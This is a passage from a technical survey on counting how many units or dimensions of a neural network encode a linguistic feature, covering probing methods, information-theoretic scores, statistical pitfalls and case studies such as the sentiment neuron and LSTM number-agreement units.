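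To restrict the probe to a set C, they delete the entries of μ_v for all other dimensions and the corresponding rows and columns of Σ_v. What remains is exactly the normal distribution of the dimensions in C, so no retraining is necessary. Bayes' rule then turns it into a prediction:

p(v | h_C) = p(v) × N(h_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C) / (the sum of the same product over all values)

Here N is the density of the normal distribution, and the subscript C marks the reduced vector and matrix. The method handles the copied dimensions correctly because Σ_v contains their covariance, and the probe in effect computes new weights for every subset.

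Greedy search then runs as before, but each of the 37,175 trials requires only a calculation. At each step, it adds the dimension that most increases the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log p(v | h_C) for the correct values on a validation set.

The Gaussian probe is linear only if all values of the feature have the same covariance matrix. Suppose a unit stays near zero for present-tense verbs and is either strongly positive or strongly negative for past-tense ones. The Gaussian probe can read tense from this unit because the variances differ, but a linear probe can't, because the averages are the same. Dimension counts from the two types of probe are therefore not strictly comparable.

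### Measuring information instead of accuracy

Accuracy can be misleading when one value is much more common than the others. For Latin, the probe averaged slightly over 65% across properties, which sounds respectable, but always guessing the most common value would also have averaged 65%. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore relied mainly on mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce the uncertainty about the property:

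I(V; h_C) = H(V) − H(V | h_C)

H(V) is the entropy of the property in bits, which is 1 for two equally common values. H(V | h_C) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. It can't be calculated directly, but the probe's average −log₂ p(v | h_C) for the correct answers on test data gives an estimate that tends to be too high. Subtracting this estimate from H(V) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, apart from sampling error. Dividing the result by H(V) puts it on a scale where 0 means no information and 1 means complete information.

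The score also depends on the probe's confidence. Consider two probes for an evenly split property, both right 90% of the time. If the first always assigns its answer a probability of 90%, its score is 0.53. If the second always assigns 99%, its score is only 0.32, because confident mistakes lower the score more. A badly overconfident probe can score below zero, although true mutual information is never negative.

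Adding a dimension can't reduce the true information, but it can reduce the estimate if the probe models the new dimension badly. To correct for this, the researchers gave each set the highest estimate among its evaluated subsets, and did the same for accuracy.

### About 10 dimensions against about 35

The study covered properties such as number, gender, case and tense, with labels from the Universal Dependencies collection of annotated sentences. It compared word vectors from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, with those from BERT, where a word's vector depends on the sentence. The researchers used the last layer of multilingual BERT and selected 50 dimensions for each property in each language.

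Averaged over all languages and properties, fastText needed roughly 10 dimensions and BERT about 35. The best two fastText dimensions gave a normalised information of 0.306, about twice as much as BERT's best two. For a property with two equally common values, a probe would score 0.306 if it were right 81% of the time and gave each of its answers a probability of 81%. With 50 dimensions, the gap between fastText and BERT shrank to 0.053. Using the full vector instead of 50 dimensions improved accuracy little or not at all.

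The pattern held for most properties and languages. The exceptions were the Indic languages, where BERT's best two dimensions carried more information than fastText's. With 50 dimensions, BERT also did better than fastText on animacy, gender and number.

The figures of 10 and 35 are approximate, because they mark roughly where the average curves level off rather than where they cross a fixed threshold. The standard fastText vectors also have only 300 dimensions, so 10 is about 3% of the vector, while 35 of 768 is about 5%. That difference is smaller than the raw counts suggest. The difference at two dimensions is better evidence that fastText is more focal, because it doesn't depend on judging where a curve levels off.

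The study's main technical weakness is its assumption that activations follow a normal distribution. One pair of fastText dimensions is informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but is clearly not normally distributed. The researchers' probe had not favoured this pair, and they found it only by fitting another type of distribution. For grammatical case, the uncorrected information estimates began to fall after a certain number of dimensions, which is another sign of a poor fit. Some properties may therefore be more focal than the study found.

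These results are now mainly of historical interest. They describe word vectors and an early transformer, and the dimensions studied were layer outputs rather than MLP neurons. But the study showed that a classifier may need only a small part of the vector to detect a property, even when no single dimension is dedicated to it.

### Ranking by weight and training on random subsets

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues used an older and simpler method in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2019). They trained one linear probe on all the dimensions, with both L1 and L2 penalties, and ranked the dimensions by the size of their weights, which requires no search. They found that some linguistic categories were more dispersed than others.

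Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that a ranking based on performance would be more reliable, because weights depend on more than how informative each dimension is. A dimension that varies between −0.01 and 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one that varies between −1 and 1 to have the same effect. Two copies of an informative dimension may each get half the weight they would have alone, and so rank below a less informative dimension that has no copy. The weights also depend on the strength of the penalties.

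In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) kept the linear probe but trained it to work with some dimensions missing. At each training step, the method draws random subsets of dimensions, sets the others to zero and adjusts the weights to predict the property from what remains. This produces one set of weights that works reasonably well for many subsets.

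The method also learns which dimensions to draw. In one version, each dimension *d* has a weight w_d and enters the subset independently with probability w_d / (1 + w_d). The other version picks a subset size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then draws a subset of that size, favouring dimensions with high weights. Training rewards both good predictions and variety among the subsets, so that the method doesn't settle on one subset too early. The linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which every dimension is always present.

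Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on random subsets of dimensions in multilingual BERT, covering 29 combinations of language and property. With ten dimensions, the version that fixes the size first extracted more information than the ordinary linear probe in 99% of comparisons, but more than the Gaussian probe in only 50%. With 250 dimensions, it did better than both in at least 99%. The Gaussian probe's average score fell to about −62 at that size because it was extremely confident in wrong answers. It was still often more accurate than the new probes, so the best choice depends on whether confidence matters. When the researchers searched for the best dimensions instead of choosing them at random, the Gaussian probe still scored slightly higher on small sets.

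A probe that shares one set of weights across all subsets performs somewhat worse than one retrained for each subset. For six of the combinations, the researchers retrained a probe from scratch on every subset. With 50 random dimensions, the retrained probes extracted an average of 0.36 of the available information, compared with 0.21 for the shared probe. A count based on a shared probe may therefore be too high, since a retrained probe could reach the same score with fewer dimensions.

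With the new probe, gender also took more dimensions in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. Separating three classes is harder and can take more dimensions even when each gender has its own unit, so the two Slavic languages don't necessarily use a less focal code. The 30 most informative dimensions for number overlapped between several languages more than chance would explain, which suggests that BERT reuses some dimensions across languages.

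### Sparse probes and model size

Gurnee and colleagues applied the count to the MLP neurons of language models. Their k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most *k* nonzero weights. They compared several quick ways to rank neurons, including by the difference in a neuron's average activation with and without the feature, by its mutual information with the label, and by its weight in an L1-penalized probe.

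They also introduced two more careful methods. Adaptive thresholding works in the opposite direction from greedy search. It trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them alone and repeats, in this case from 256 neurons down to one. If *k* halves each time, the whole curve takes only nine probes. But a neuron dropped early can't return, even if it would have been useful in a smaller set.

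The other method, optimal sparse probing, uses an algorithm that can prove that no other set of *k* neurons does better on the training data. This is feasible only for small *k*. The researchers first selected the neurons with the largest difference in averages, so the proof covers only those neurons.

Because accuracy is also misleading for rare features, Gurnee and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

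F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that always outputs "no" has a recall of zero and therefore an F1 score of zero, even if it classifies most inputs correctly.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features in seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features fell into ten groups, including programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. For each model and each *k*, the number of dimensions the classifier could use, the paper took the layer with the best F1 score and averaged the results within each group.

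On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but the trend varied by feature group. Programming languages and facts about people became more focal as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some of the simplest features, such as capitalisation or spacing, seemed most focal in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes that have opposite effects on the number of neurons a probe needs as models grow. Larger models learn rarer features, and some of these get a neuron that smaller models don't have. But larger models can also split a feature into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting online. A probe for "all capitals" then needs several neurons in the large model, even though its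 representation is more detailed.

The average trend may also be partly due to larger models having more neurons to choose from. The largest model has about 524,000 MLP neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so the best match for a given feature would probably be somewhat better in the largest model even if both used the same kind of code. The feature would still be more focal by the count, but this would be weaker evidence about how the larger model organises its features.

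### Scores that need no threshold

Some researchers skip the search and measure how concentrated a feature's direction is. The Hoyer score does this for a vector **w** with *n* entries by comparing the sum of their absolute values, ‖w‖₁, with the vector's length, ‖w‖₂:

Hoyer(w) = (√n − ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂) / (√n − 1)

The score is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. Multiplying the vector by a constant doesn't change the score. *DeepHoyer* (2019) uses the measure to train networks with fewer nonzero weights. According to that paper, the measure meets five of six criteria from a survey of sparsity measures, more than any other common measure.

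Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) used the score in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, a study of the image classifier ResNet50. They decomposed the activations of its next-to-last layer into 10,000 directions, about five times the number of units, and scored each one. Some directions scored close to 1, meaning they lay almost entirely on one unit, while others were much more spread out. The score was not clearly related to how much of the network's computation a feature required.

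These features are directions that an algorithm found, not labeled properties, and the algorithm allowed only nonnegative entries. That restriction tends to produce vectors with many zeros, so the scores may partly reflect the method rather than the network.

The Hoyer score can also disagree with the dimension count. In the earlier 16-dimensional example, the weights of the best probe are proportional to the class averages. The score is 1 for the focal code and 0 for the spread code. The mixed code scores only 0.23, even though its best dimension alone gives 93.3% accuracy. A code that spreads the same separation evenly over seven dimensions and leaves nine unused scores higher, at 0.45, but its best dimension alone gives only 77.5%. The many small weights in the mixed code lower its score, although a person reading only one dimension could ignore them.

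Research on disentangled representations, in which each dimension is supposed to carry one property, offers another type of score. A gap score compares the most informative dimension with the runner-up:

gap = (I(V; h_first) − I(V; h_second)) / H(V)

Some versions replace mutual information with the accuracy of a probe on each dimension. A large gap between the top two dimensions shows that one stands out. A small gap is ambiguous, because it occurs both when a feature is spread evenly over many dimensions and when two identical units each carry the whole feature. In the second case the feature is completely focal and its count is 1, since a classifier needs only one of the two units.

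Completeness, a related score, takes every dimension into account. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, train a classifier to predict a property and divide its reliance on the dimensions into shares R₁, R₂, … that add up to 1. With logarithms to base *n*, the number of dimensions, the score is

completeness = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢ log Rᵢ

Completeness is 1 if a single dimension has the entire share and 0 if all dimensions have equal shares. If seven of 16 dimensions have equal shares and the rest have none, it is 0.30. The companion score, disentanglement, applies the same formula to one dimension's shares across properties, and is high if the dimension is useful for only one of them. Completeness corresponds to focality, and disentanglement to a weak form of monosemanticity, limited to the properties in the study.

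Mueller and colleagues calculated both scores for sparse autoencoders trained on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most autoencoder entries were useful for only one property, but each property was spread over many entries, so disentanglement was high and completeness low. The accuracy of a k-sparse probe generally stopped improving at about ten entries. This count complements the low completeness score by showing that the spread is still modest.

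### Recent uses of the count

Researchers now use sparse probes for many purposes and follow different rules for when to stop adding dimensions, so it is risky to compare dimension counts across studies.

In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) used the linguistic features in which two sentences differ to predict the distance between BERT's vectors for them. This reverses the usual approach of predicting a feature from activations. They ranked the units of each layer by how well the prediction worked for each unit alone, then added units one at a time. The fit was best with 10 to 100 of the 768 units.

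This range is similar to the 35 dimensions that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found for BERT, but it has a different meaning because it covers all the features in the data set together. The fit gets worse with more units because the added units also respond to things that are not on the list of features. These units may still contain information about the listed features, and a decoding probe could give the unhelpful ones a weight of zero.

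Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) ran a larger search in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looking for dimensions that distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. They combined the vectors from all 12 layers of BERT, giving 9,216 dimensions, and used text from six language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. For each language model's text, they trained a probe with an L1 penalty 15 times on different parts of the data and kept the dimensions that the probe selected in at least 12 of the 15 runs.

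This left between 45 and 62 dimensions, depending on the model that had written the text. A probe on these alone was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe on all 9,216. Any two training runs also shared far more dimensions than expected by chance, even though an L1 probe can choose arbitrarily among dimensions that carry the same information.

The number of dimensions depends partly on the settings, though. Blicharz and Grunwald chose the penalty strength to make the selection as stable as possible while keeping at least 50 dimensions in each run. A stronger penalty would have kept fewer, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. The study therefore shows that about 50 dimensions are enough for most of the accuracy, but not that so many are needed.

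Other recent work fixes *k* in advance and uses accuracy to compare different sets of units. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for 1, 20 and 100 autoencoder entries on four text classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news stories. It also tests 20 active entries chosen at random. This baseline is useful because almost any 20 entries may be enough for an easy task, and a high score for the best 20 is then little evidence of how focal the property is.

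In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used sparse probes to compare ordinary MLP neurons with transcoders, which are learned replacements for an MLP layer in which only a few units are active at a time. They kept only the strongest neuron activations for each token and tested both kinds of unit on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The neurons did at least as well in all eight comparisons, which covered models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, even though transcoders have many more units and might be expected to match a given concept better. Transcoders did better mainly at detecting specific two-word phrases, and there the researchers found that a probe can score highly on a unit that doesn't really represent the phrase.

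## How the dimension count can mislead

A dimension count depends on a probe's score, which can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with how the network represents the feature. As a result, the count can make a feature look focal when it isn't, or miss a unit that carries it.

### The best of many useless units

Suppose a layer has 10,000 units that switch on and off at random, and a researcher scores each of them on 100 examples, half of which have the feature. A unit gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The chance that a given unit gets at least 69 right is about 0.00009, so the expected number of units that do is

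10,000 × 0.00009 ≈ 0.9

The best of the 10,000 will therefore score about 69%, although none of them carries any information. The best of 524,000 such units, roughly the number of MLP neurons in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, would score about 73%. With 1,000 examples instead of 100, the best of 10,000 would score only about 56%.

Testing the chosen unit on new examples solves most of the problem, because a useless unit's accuracy will fall to about 50%. A researcher with no examples to spare can instead apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of units tried. Keeping the overall risk at 5% across 10,000 units would mean requiring a unit to get at least 73 of the 100 examples right.

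Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied this correction to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Using hospital emergency records, they looked for units that respond to a single category of diagnosis. They scored every pair of unit and diagnosis by the unit's rank among all 2,304 units for that diagnosis and by how strongly the unit favoured that diagnosis over the rest. The best pair was significant after correction in only two of four prediction tasks. In one of the other two, the best pair's unit ranked first for its diagnosis, but the corrected p-value was 1.00. A top rank alone is not evidence, since some unit has to come first for every diagnosis even if all the units are noise.

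An untrained network is often a stricter comparison than pure noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper reports that in a BERT model with random weights, some components of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons removes the weak correlations, but the probe's success may be real, because even random weights preserve some information about which words a review contains. The feature would then be readable from the network even though training didn't put it there. If the trained network is compared with 20 randomly initialised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is just below 0.05.

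The most direct way to check for focality is to compare the activations with a random rotation of them. The paper also recommends this comparison, and de Varda and colleagues used it on the residual stream. If the best single coordinate does as well after rotation as before, the units are no better than arbitrary directions.

### Rare features

Accuracy is a poor score for a rare feature because always guessing the most common value can do just as well, as it did for Torroba Hennigen and colleagues in Latin. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, gives a unit that never fires only 0.5, but it is still too lenient when a feature is rare. For a unit that is either on or off, AUC is the average of two rates: how often the unit fires when the feature is present, and how often it stays off when the feature is absent. The table shows three units on 10,000 inputs, 100 of which have the feature.

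| Unit | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 99% | 0.50 | undefined | 0 |
| Fires on all 100 and on 100 others | 99% | 0.995 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Fires on all 100 and on 900 others | 91% | 0.955 | 10% | 0.18 |

The third unit has an excellent AUC, although nine out of ten of its firings are wrong.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores that researchers use to judge whether a concept describes a unit. In one test, they deleted a random half of the concept's labels, which should lower the score. The AUC for predicting the concept from the unit fell by more than 0.001 for only about 53% of the units, while F1 fell by that much for about 94%. In the other test, they added as many false labels as there were true ones. F1, correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve were among the five scores that passed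 both tests, while accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC each failed at least one. The failures came mainly from concepts that were present in few inputs.

Balancing the data doesn't solve the problem if the aim is to detect the feature in ordinary text. A unit that fires on every example with the feature and on 2% of the rest has a precision of 98% on a balanced test set. If the feature occurs once in 10,000 words of ordinary text, the unit's precision there is about 0.5%.

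### Units that track something else

A unit may also respond to something that merely accompanies the feature. Suppose that 95% of the French passages in a collection come from parliamentary debates, but 5% of the English ones do. A unit that responds to debates in either language will then identify French with 95% accuracy. Testing it on held-out passages from the same collection won't expose the error, because they have the same imbalance. The researcher needs a test set with as many debates in English as in French, on which the unit's accuracy would fall to 50%.

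Shabalin and Piotrowski found a clear case of this when they tested whether single neurons detect two-word phrases, or bigrams. They used 1,500 phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they collected 1,600 passages containing it and 1,600 containing only one of its words. They then used a probe to distinguish the two groups by the activations at the position of the second word.

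Neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B identified phrases with a mean AUC of 0.988. That figure probably reflects several neurons combined, since in each of the first six layers single neurons averaged between 0.85 and 0.89, while sets of eight averaged between 0.98 and 0.99. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked up the passage of web text that most activated the best single neuron for each phrase. The passage contained the phrase in 0.0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the learned features of a transcoder.

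A neuron can score well without detecting the phrase "social security". A neuron that responds to text about government benefits would separate many passages about social security from passages about airport security or social media. Several neurons can do better if some respond to "social" and others to "security", because a weighted sum can require both, just as it could pick out the red square from separate units for colour and shape.

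The strongest passage shows only what activates a neuron most, so a phrase missing from it could still activate the neuron reliably at a moderate level. A simple threshold would then detect the phrase poorly in ordinary text, because everything that activates the neuron more strongly would also pass the threshold. AUC does not show this problem. Two transcoders for another model, Qwen 3 4B, had similar AUCs, but the strongest passage contained the phrase 21.7% of the time for one and 2.6% for the other.

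Looking only at a unit's strongest examples is risky as well, because they may have several things in common. Ji, Hu and colleagues (*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, 2026) inferred two concepts from the images that most activated one neuron in an image classifier: a curly, dense coat and a small, round beard. In tests, the first concept activated the neuron at a rate of 0.98 and the second at only 0.26.

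### The choice of text

A unit's apparent meaning can also change from one collection of text to another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated unit 221 in BERT's final layer. The top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. Those from a collection of novels described someone taking out an object, such as a document or a business card.

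Across four collections of sentences, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the ten sentences that activated a unit most strongly, compared with 14% of the sets of ten random sentences. The figure was 82% for random directions, so a clear pattern was not evidence that the unit itself was special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion largely to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten farthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so each supplies a different group of similar sentences. The study examined the output of BERT's last layer, where there is less theoretical reason to expect meaningful axes than in MLP neurons. MLP neurons may therefore be more consistent,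 but confirming this would require testing them on several collections.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a November 2026 LessWrong post, testingthewaters raised the same question about recent work on MLP neurons, asking which texts Tigges and colleagues had based their neuron descriptions on. The post suggests trying unusual inputs, including gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that the descriptions fail on such text. But a monitoring tool would need to work on these inputs, and a good score on ordinary web text is weak evidence that it would.

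Resampling can show how much a result depends on the particular examples in a collection. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that repeats the search for a unit's concept on many random resamples of the data and reports a set of likely concepts instead of one best guess. The method bounds the chance that the set misses the right concept if certain assumptions hold, including that the right concept is among the candidates. Resampling Quora questions also can't show what a unit does on novels, so tests on other collections are still needed.

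### What the probe contributes

A powerful probe can learn a task largely by itself, using the activations only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes on ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No language model represents these made-up labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

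| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly as well as it can predict real parts of speech, and even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Extra dimensions make individual words easier to identify. If accuracy keeps rising as a researcher adds dimensions, the probe may be getting better at recognising words rather than finding more of the feature, in which case the dimension count will be too high.

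Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to using the control task as that baseline. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best model for the control task therefore memorises each word's label and guesses the most common label for any word it hasn't seen. The objection is fair in that low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. A more direct check is to test the probe on words absent from its training data.

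Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluate probes by the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than by accuracy. A probe that has to memorise many cases needs a longer message than one that can apply a simple rule, even if both are equally accurate. In their experiments, this measure didn't require the careful choice of probe size that selectivity does.

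The probe also affects comparisons between methods for choosing dimensions. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that earlier studies ranked dimensions with a probe and then judged the ranking with the same probe. They separated the two steps in multilingual BERT. They ranked dimensions by the weights of a linear probe, by greedy search with the Gaussian probe, and by the difference between a dimension's average activations for each value of the property. They then tested every ranking with both probes, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

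In almost half of the combinations, the top-ranked dimensions always did better than random ones, and random ones did better than the bottom-ranked. In the rest, one probe was so much better that, beyond a certain number of dimensions, it did better with random or even bottom-ranked dimensions than the other did with its top-ranked ones. The better probe was sometimes the Gaussian one, which also memorised more, and sometimes the linear one. On small sets, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. A high count can therefore come from a poor probe or a poor ranking, and researchers can tell which only by changing one while keeping the other fixed.

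### Redundant units

If ten units carry identical copies of a feature, the dimension count is 1 because any one of them is enough. A low count therefore doesn't show that the other units lack the feature.

Noisy copies can instead raise the count. Suppose each of the ten units is right 90% of the time, and their noise is independent and normally distributed. Combining two units gives 96.5% accuracy, and combining three gives 98.7%. The count is therefore 1 if the required accuracy is 90%, 2 if it is 95% and 3 if it is 98%, even though each unit is a good detector by itself.

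A researcher can find such copies by counting how many units reach the required accuracy alone, or by excluding the best unit and repeating the search. With ten exact copies, the dimension count stays at 1 until all ten have been excluded. If a feature depends on one unit, accuracy drops as soon as that unit is excluded.

### Whether the network uses the unit

A successful probe shows that a researcher can read a feature from a unit, but the network may never use that unit for the feature. Ablating the unit can show whether it does. The evidence is strongest when ablation worsens behaviour that depends on the feature but not other behaviour. For instance, when Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of a few transcoder features that matched single neurons, a language model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

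The absence of an effect is harder to interpret because units can be redundant. Suppose two units are both 1 when a feature is present and both 0 when it is absent, and a later unit fires if their sum exceeds 0.5. The later unit uses both, but removing just one doesn't change when it fires, while removing both stops it from firing.

Antverg and Belinkov ran into this problem in multilingual BERT. In most cases, they could set about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero without affecting the predicted words. So they also tried shifting activations from the average for one value of a property towards the average for another:

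new hᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ × (average of hᵢ for the other value − average of hᵢ for the current value)

They did this for Spanish gender with 50 dimensions in layer 2. In 37% of cases, the model then predicted the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing 50 dimensions from the same ranking never had this effect and caused errors of any kind in only 1% of cases. This is probably because zeroing some dimensions leaves the same information intact in others, whereas shifting them adds information that contradicts it.

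The shifts were large, with αᵢ as high as 8 for the top-ranked dimension. The experiment therefore shows that later layers respond to these dimensions, but not how much they rely on them at normal activation levels. It also shows that the best dimensions for reading a property are not always the best for changing it. The ranking by differences in averages was usually the worst of the three for probing, but usually the most effective for changing the model's predictions.

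### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state what their claim covers, how uncertain it is and which alternatives they have ruled out. For a claim that a feature is focal, this means stating:

- the model, the layer, the number of units searched and the type of probe;
- the source of the text, how common the feature is in it, and what the examples without the feature look like;
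- the accuracy required for the count and the full curve of scores against the number of dimensions, measured on examples that played no part in training or selection, with F1 or a similar score if the feature is rare;
- the range of results across resamples and on at least one other collection of text;
- the scores for the same search on randomly rotated activations and on an untrained network;
- how many other units reach the required accuracy alone;
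- whether the claim is only that people can read the feature from the unit or also that the network uses it, and in the second case, which outputs changed when the researchers altered the unit and which did not.

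## Features found on single units in trained networks

Most of the best-documented focal features were found before 2025, in designs that transformers have largely replaced or in models much smaller than current ones. They are still worth knowing because researchers tested these units in several ways, and others often rechecked the results.

### Sentiment in a model of product reviews (2017)

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network was a type of LSTM, a recurrent design that reads text in order and carries a memory vector from one step to the next. This one had 4,096 units, each of which changes at every step according to

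new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes separately for each unit. They control how much of its old value the unit keeps and how much new information it takes in. Because they multiply each coordinate separately, they treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions, much as ReLU does in an MLP block.

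Radford and colleagues ran whole reviews through the network and trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty on the final activations. One unit stood out, and a threshold on it alone classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. On another set of film reviews, the full classifier matched some earlier systems after training on only about a dozen labeled examples. Ng's theorem suggests that a probe with an L1 penalty should need few labeled examples when a feature is focal.

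Clamping the unit to +1 made the network generate positive reviews, and clamping it to −1 made it generate negative ones. Some of the negative reviews still contained a positive sentence, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Radford and colleagues concluded that a single unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested that conclusion in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training classifiers with and without the unit on four collections of reviews.

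| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit only | All other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

The sentiment unit alone is less than one point behind the full vector on IMDB, but about three points behind on the other collections. Removing it from the vector makes almost no difference on any collection. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 random units, and most did better than the sentiment unit alone. A random set of 100 has only about a 2% chance of including that unit, so the other units must also contain plenty of information about sentiment.

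Sentiment in this network is therefore both focal and redundant. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input after the network had finished reading, so the deletion test doesn't show that the network could do without it. The clamping experiment is better evidence about how the network itself uses the unit, though it shows only that the output responds to extreme values.

The end of a text also had a large influence. Adding the word "Wonderful" to each test sentence lowered the full classifier's accuracy on the Stanford data from 91.76% to 52.17%. One extra word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to about 50%. A classifier that used the average activation over the whole text was much less affected. The final activations seem to reflect the sentiment of recent words more than that of the whole review.

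A retrained copy of the network also developed a sentiment unit, with the opposite sign. In transformers, sentiment seems to be less closely aligned with individual hidden dimensions. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in activation space captures most of it across a range of models, and that changing activations along this direction affects the models' behaviour.

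### Grammatical number in a recurrent network (2019)

In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", not with the nearer noun "car". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM trained to predict words in Wikipedia articles keeps track of this agreement. The network had two layers of 650 units each. To find the important units, they set each of the 1,300 to zero in turn and checked how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

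Two units stood out because removing them greatly reduced accuracy, unit 776 only when the subject was plural and unit 988 only when it was singular. A dash in the table means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Start of sentence | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100% | – | – |
| The boys | 100% | – | – |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
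| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |

Without the relevant unit, the network does no better than chance (50%) on the difficult sentences. On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect there, and its role became clear only with sentences designed to test it.

When the subject appears, a number unit stores its grammatical number. While the network reads "near the car", the unit's forget gate stays close to 1 and its input gate close to 0, so the second noun can't overwrite the stored value. Unit 1150 helps control these gates. It is active from the subject until the verb, and its unusually strong connections keep the forget gates of both number units open and their input gates shut. The main findings also held in networks trained from other random starting weights.

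Removing either number unit did little harm when the verb came soon after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from all the units except those two, and tested it at each later word of sentences whose two nouns differed in number. It worked well for a few words, but by the second noun its AUC had fallen to about zero, which means it was consistently wrong rather than guessing. Its predictions now matched the number of the second noun.

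They identified ten of these short-range units. While the network reads the subject, the subject's number can be decoded from any one of them with an AUC above 0.9, but each unit switches when another noun arrives. Removing all ten reduced the network's performance on easy sentences more than removing ten random units did. Number is therefore focal at the subject, with many units each sufficient to carry it, but a few words later the network depends on two units to retain it. Counting dimensions only at the subject would miss this difference.

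*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) built on these results to study sentences with one dependency inside another. The mechanism may be specific to recurrent networks, since a transformer can use attention to retrieve the subject's grammatical number and doesn't have to hold it in memory.

### French, program code and word pairs (2023)

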